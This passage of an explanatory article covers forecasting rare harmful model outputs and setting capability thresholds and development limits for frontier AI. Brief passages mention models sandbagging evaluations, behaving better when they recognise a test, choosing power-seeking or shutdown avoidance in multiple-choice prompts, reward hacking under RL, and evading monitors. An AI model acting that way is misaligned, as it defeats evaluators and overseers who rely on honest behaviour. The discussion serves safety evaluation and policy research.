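2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test queries scored at least that high. In a test of 1,000 queries, the share is 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
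4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share against the score. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, implies that this relationship is nearly straight at the top end for a wide class of distributions.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line means that −ln p for the riskiest query follows a power law in the number of queries. Suppose the tenth-highest value of p in a test of 1,000 queries is 0.03% and the highest is 1.8%. Then −ln p is about 8 and 4, so a tenfold increase in queries halves it. Extending that pattern gives these forecasts.

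| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest query | Chance that the riskiest query succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 61% |

If testers had taken only one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, they would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any failure. According to the forecast, a million queries will probably include one that produces a failure more than half the time.

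Developers may also want to know the chance of at least one failure across all queries, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. It is one minus the product of every query's chance of not failing. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The aggregate risk can therefore be high even when no single query is likely to fail.

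To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, meant to elicit instructions for making it. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to make forecasts for 90,000.

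The average error across the main tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that assumed a bell curve for the scores of all the queries, instead of fitting only the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

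Those tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, but a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or more answers to each query and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would work more than half the time.

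They also forecast whether any of up to 90,000 system prompts, which set a model's role, would lead it to choose an option such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the predicted probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But these were synthetic multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it is free to act.

The forecasts depend on only ten values, so a few unusual test queries can change them considerably. The experiments extrapolated across three orders of magnitude at most, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale but could not check this because generating billions of queries was too expensive.

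The experiments also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, but real users change what they ask as models improve, and attackers adapt to what works. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test queries from past use or a small trial release. A developer could also track the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use and update the forecast as new kinds of query arrive.

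## Setting a pass mark on a graded scale

A developer that can forecast that its model will give a dangerous answer once in 100,000 queries still has to decide whether to release it. Releasing a model, pausing its training and bringing it under a law are all yes-or-no decisions, so someone has to choose the point on a graded measure at which the decision changes, even if the ability rises smoothly through that point. If nobody chooses it in advance, someone will choose it later, with a finished model and a launch date to consider.

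### The quantity, the line and the margin

A bridge's weight limit depends on three things: the quantity measured, which is a lorry's weight; the threshold at which the bridge becomes unsafe; and the safety margin between that threshold and the lower figure posted on the sign. People who argue about limits on AI often confuse the three. Someone who says computing power is a poor guide to danger is disputing the quantity, while someone who says a limit would come too early may be disputing either the threshold or the margin.

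A limit on AI needs a margin because scores contain errors and because models keep improving while a company tests them and prepares safeguards:

margin = measurement error + rate of progress × (time between tests + time to prepare safeguards)

The AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, gives a realistic rate of improvement. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, Anthropic's unreleased models scored 175.8 in August 2026 and 186.3 in November, a gain of 3.5 points a month. Suppose a company decides that a model scoring 200 would be dangerous without new safeguards. Its scores may be 3 points too low, it tests every month, and the safeguards take two months to prepare. The margin has to cover the possible error and three months of improvement, which is 3 + 3.5 × 3 = 13.5 points. Work on the safeguards therefore has to start at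 186.5, just above the November model's score. If the safeguards take six months, work has to start at 172.5.

A company that tests its models only before public release needs a larger margin, because its staff use new models before then. The unreleased August model had a pretraining loss of 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released later.

### How developers test for a dangerous ability

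Large developers publish safety policies that name capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards. One common threshold is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop the most advanced models. Its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three ways to check whether a model has reached a threshold.

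A relative assessment compares the new model with one the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on the relevant benchmarks, the developer can usually stop testing. A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill that experts think most would-be attackers lack, such as practical laboratory technique. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a simulated part of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the developer compares the two groups' success rates. Threat simulations give the most direct evidence, but they take longer and need human participants.

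The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers use unsaturated benchmarks for relative assessments. It also mentions perplexity on scientific text as an early signal they can track during training, before ordinary benchmarks are useful.

Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, notes that 16 AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. It argues that commitments to act once a model reaches a given level depend on accurate evaluations, and that capability evaluations are not on track to fill that role.

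### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

A bottleneck test measures a skill that an attacker would need. A model that lacks the skill probably can't provide dangerous help, so a failure is strong evidence of safety. A pass is much weaker evidence of danger, because an attack needs many other skills too.

Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model has the dangerous ability. The table applies Bayes' rule, which updates a probability based on new evidence, to four versions of a test.

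| Test | Pass rate of models with the ability | Pass rate of models without it | Chance of the ability after a pass | Chance after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 98% | 20% | 55% | 0.6% |
| Easier for newer models | 98% | 60% | 29% | 1.2% |
| Saturated | 98% | 97% | 20% | 14% |
| Hard, but capable models often underperform | 70% | 20% | 47% | 9% |

A failure on the hard test nearly settles whether the model is dangerous. Almost every model passes the saturated test, so a pass leaves the estimate at its starting value of 20%. The last row shows why a failure rules out danger only if the testers got the model's best performance. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model can also score low because it refuses to answer or deliberately underperforms (sandbagging).

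CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, a skill that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as a prerequisite for original research. In 2024 AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time, which was a good reason to think that they couldn't yet do research alone. Fifteen months later they had saturated the benchmark, so a pass no longer helps to decide whether a model can do original research. METR's time horizon had a similar problem when Claude Mythos Preview reached the measurement's upper limit of about 16 hours. If a safety policy had set a threshold of 40 hours, METR's tasks could not have shown whether the model met it.

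### A threshold on the pace of progress

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, meaning a dramatic speed-up in AI development caused by AI itself. Because the threshold is about speed, the company needs to know how fast its models are improving as well as how capable they are. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic introduced its version of the index in the safety-policy evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview.

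The threshold applies if the company observes the speed-up or expects it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that the company already appeared to have crossed it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

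The word "expected" provides a safety margin by letting safeguards start before anyone can measure the speed-up reliably. METR's range for the overall acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, which is too wide to show whether Anthropic had crossed a line set at exactly double. But the decision then depends on the company's own forecast. A cautious company can act early, but a less cautious one could forecast slower progress, and outsiders would find it hard to prove either wrong.

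### Lines drawn in computing power

Laws have mostly set thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 includes a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in its definition of a frontier model, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶.

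Computing power is an attractive basis for a legal threshold because a developer can count the operations before and during training. Counting them doesn't require a test that might saturate, and a model can't lower the count by underperforming.

But Kaplan has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same and added that some of these models advanced the frontier. According to McCandlish, the 10²⁶ line can miss capable models, and an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had already fallen outside the rules because of it. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the line to 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish thinks this could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the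 company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

A fixed threshold for computing power exempts more capable models as training methods improve. Suppose the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations would be as capable as one that needed about 9 × 10²⁶ at the start. Legislators would have to lower the threshold tenfold about every two years to keep it at the same level of ability, and Anthropic's proposal would do so once.

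Kaplan expects the problem to grow. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations, even if it did not limit the pace of its own research. The company would still need computing power for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but the size of one run would not show how capable the resulting model was.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that most laws on frontier AI assume that greater ability comes from larger pretraining runs. His main reason was that pretraining might be reaching a limit while companies turned to models that reason at length when answering. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen sharply since then, so that limit hasn't appeared. The warning still holds, though, because Anthropic's figures show that pretraining can improve without larger runs.

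Lowering the threshold also covers more models that pose little danger. The EU's approach handles this better than California's because officials can use other evidence to add or remove a model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further, arguing that laws requiring developers to publish their safety practices are no longer enough and that governments need a larger role.

### Proposals to limit development in steps

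In a November 2026 OpenAI essay, the company's Jakub Pachocki called for "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He wants an industry standard that names the first limit and a concrete achievement that would allow developers to go beyond it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow in the same way.

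One of his arguments is that developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and so before most of the training that might create or reveal dangerous behaviour. He also thinks AI systems could produce a burst of pretraining advances as early as 2027, probably too fast for alignment and monitoring to keep up.

Models might reach a first limit very soon. Pachocki expects new abilities, and models that are harder to audit, at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's unreleased November model reached 0.732. If the loss keeps falling at Cotra and Denain's estimated rate of 0.156 a year, it will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, so a limit at that level would leave almost no margin.

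On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a broader version. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises its two principles. Limits on how capable superintelligence can be relative to people could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal's measure is perplexity, which OpenAI would use alongside other evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Developers could pass the first limit only if people could still monitor what the models do.

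Altman and Brockman have therefore proposed a quantity to measure and a condition for moving on, but no pass mark. They also don't say who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to one that didn't. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. For example, a limit "relative to people" needs a human reference point, and neither loss nor the ECI has one. Companies would also need to measure loss on the same text. Anthropic's strongest model has a loss of 0.225 on Anthropic's own data and OpenAI's has 0.732 on different data, so the two figures can't be compared.

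### A limit that stops the weaker model

Kaplan supports limits on development and wants to collaborate on shared measures, but he argues that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. In his comparison, o3 had a worse loss than GPT-4.5 (0.902 against 0.876) but a higher AECI (149 against 137).

If the industry had banned models with a loss below 0.89, the ban would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, although o3 was 12 points more capable. Moving the limit doesn't help, because any limit that bans o3 also bans GPT-4.5. A limit of 0.903 would ban both but allow o1, which had a loss of about 0.904 and a capability score of 142.5, higher than GPT-4.5's. That limit would also depend on differences of one or two thousandths, which a small change in the test text could reverse.

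Pachocki could reply that GPT-4.5 was the better base for further training. If later training had added 22 points to its score, the gap between GPT-4o and o3, it would have scored 159, ten above o3. A loss limit would then be sensible because it stops a model with high potential before anyone develops it. But the limit would still have allowed o3, the more capable of the two models that existed. Pachocki's proposal allows for this by including "other measurements", so Kaplan's example counts only against a limit on loss alone.

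The relationship between loss and ability also changes over time. 机器之心 reports METR's finding that OpenAI's loss has been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, while growth in its ECI scores has not sped up nearly as much. A limit of 0.70 might therefore correspond to a different level of ability in 2027 than regulators had in mind when they set it.

### Gaming and the push towards reinforcement learning

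Kaplan's second objection is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. A developer near a loss limit would want its loss to look worse. It could change how it adjusts the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or leave the test text in a format that the model rarely saw in training. Customers don't pay for low loss, and these changes wouldn't necessarily make the finished product worse.

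He thinks an index such as the ECI is harder to manipulate, because a developer that wanted a low score would have to sell a worse product or lie. This is only partly true, because a score also depends on how the developer runs the test. Anthropic tests Claude models with its best internal settings but OpenAI's models with public ones, and GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 varied greatly with the harness. A company could stay under an index limit by reporting results from a weak setup, so the limit would need fixed testing conditions and someone to enforce them.

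The third objection is that developers would respond to a cap on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning on smaller models. They might also move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the cap wouldn't apply. Kaplan considers heavier reinforcement learning riskier, because intensive training on a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores by any means. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in one of them can make a model's behaviour worse.

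His evidence comes from four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. Anthropic's automated audits scored each model for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better.

| Model, from smallest pretrained model to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The larger models did better, which fits Kaplan's view that a stronger pretrained model learns more general lessons from alignment training, though he calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison doesn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning, which is what the objection is about.

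Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, which makes them harder to monitor. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. Kaplan replies that the models that monitor others will improve too, and thinks a limit on pretraining alone is the greater risk. Nobody has published a test that compares the two risks directly.

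In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights another of Anthropic's points, that companies could spend a pause finding better training methods, so their next models might improve by more than one step when the limit moved.

### One line or several measures

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: an index such as the ECI, measured after later training; direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring; and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how much of the work people still do. The table applies simpler rules to the four OpenAI models, with illustrative limits of 0.89 for loss and 145 for the AECI score.

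| Rule | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if loss is below 0.89 | allowed | allowed | stopped | allowed |
| Stop if AECI is above 145 | allowed | allowed | allowed | stopped |
| Stop if either limit is crossed | allowed | allowed | stopped | stopped |
| Stop if both limits are crossed | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Stop if AECI is above 140 (margin of 5) | allowed | stopped | allowed | stopped |

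Combining measures works only if crossing any one limit is enough to stop a model. Suppose each of four measures has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model and a 10% chance of stopping a safe one, and their errors are independent. If crossing one limit is enough, the combined test misses less than 1% of dangerous models but stops 34% of safe ones. If a model has to cross all four, the test almost never stops a safe model but misses 76% of dangerous ones.

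The errors are unlikely to be independent, because both the index and estimates of AI's effect on research lean towards tasks that a program can check. A model with a dangerous skill of another kind could get past both. A single limit is also easier for rival companies to agree on and faster for an inspector to check. Two of Kaplan's measures, evasion of monitoring and AI's contribution to research, have no agreed unit, so companies would first have to settle how to measure them.

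To test models before release, Kaplan proposes evaluators who work inside the companies with access similar to that of staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. Faisal describes a related proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research. The wait provides a margin in time, so it can protect people even when nobody knows exactly where the line is. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. At the pace of its internal models in autumn 2026, scores on its index rise about five points in six weeks, less than half of the 13.5-point margin in the example above.
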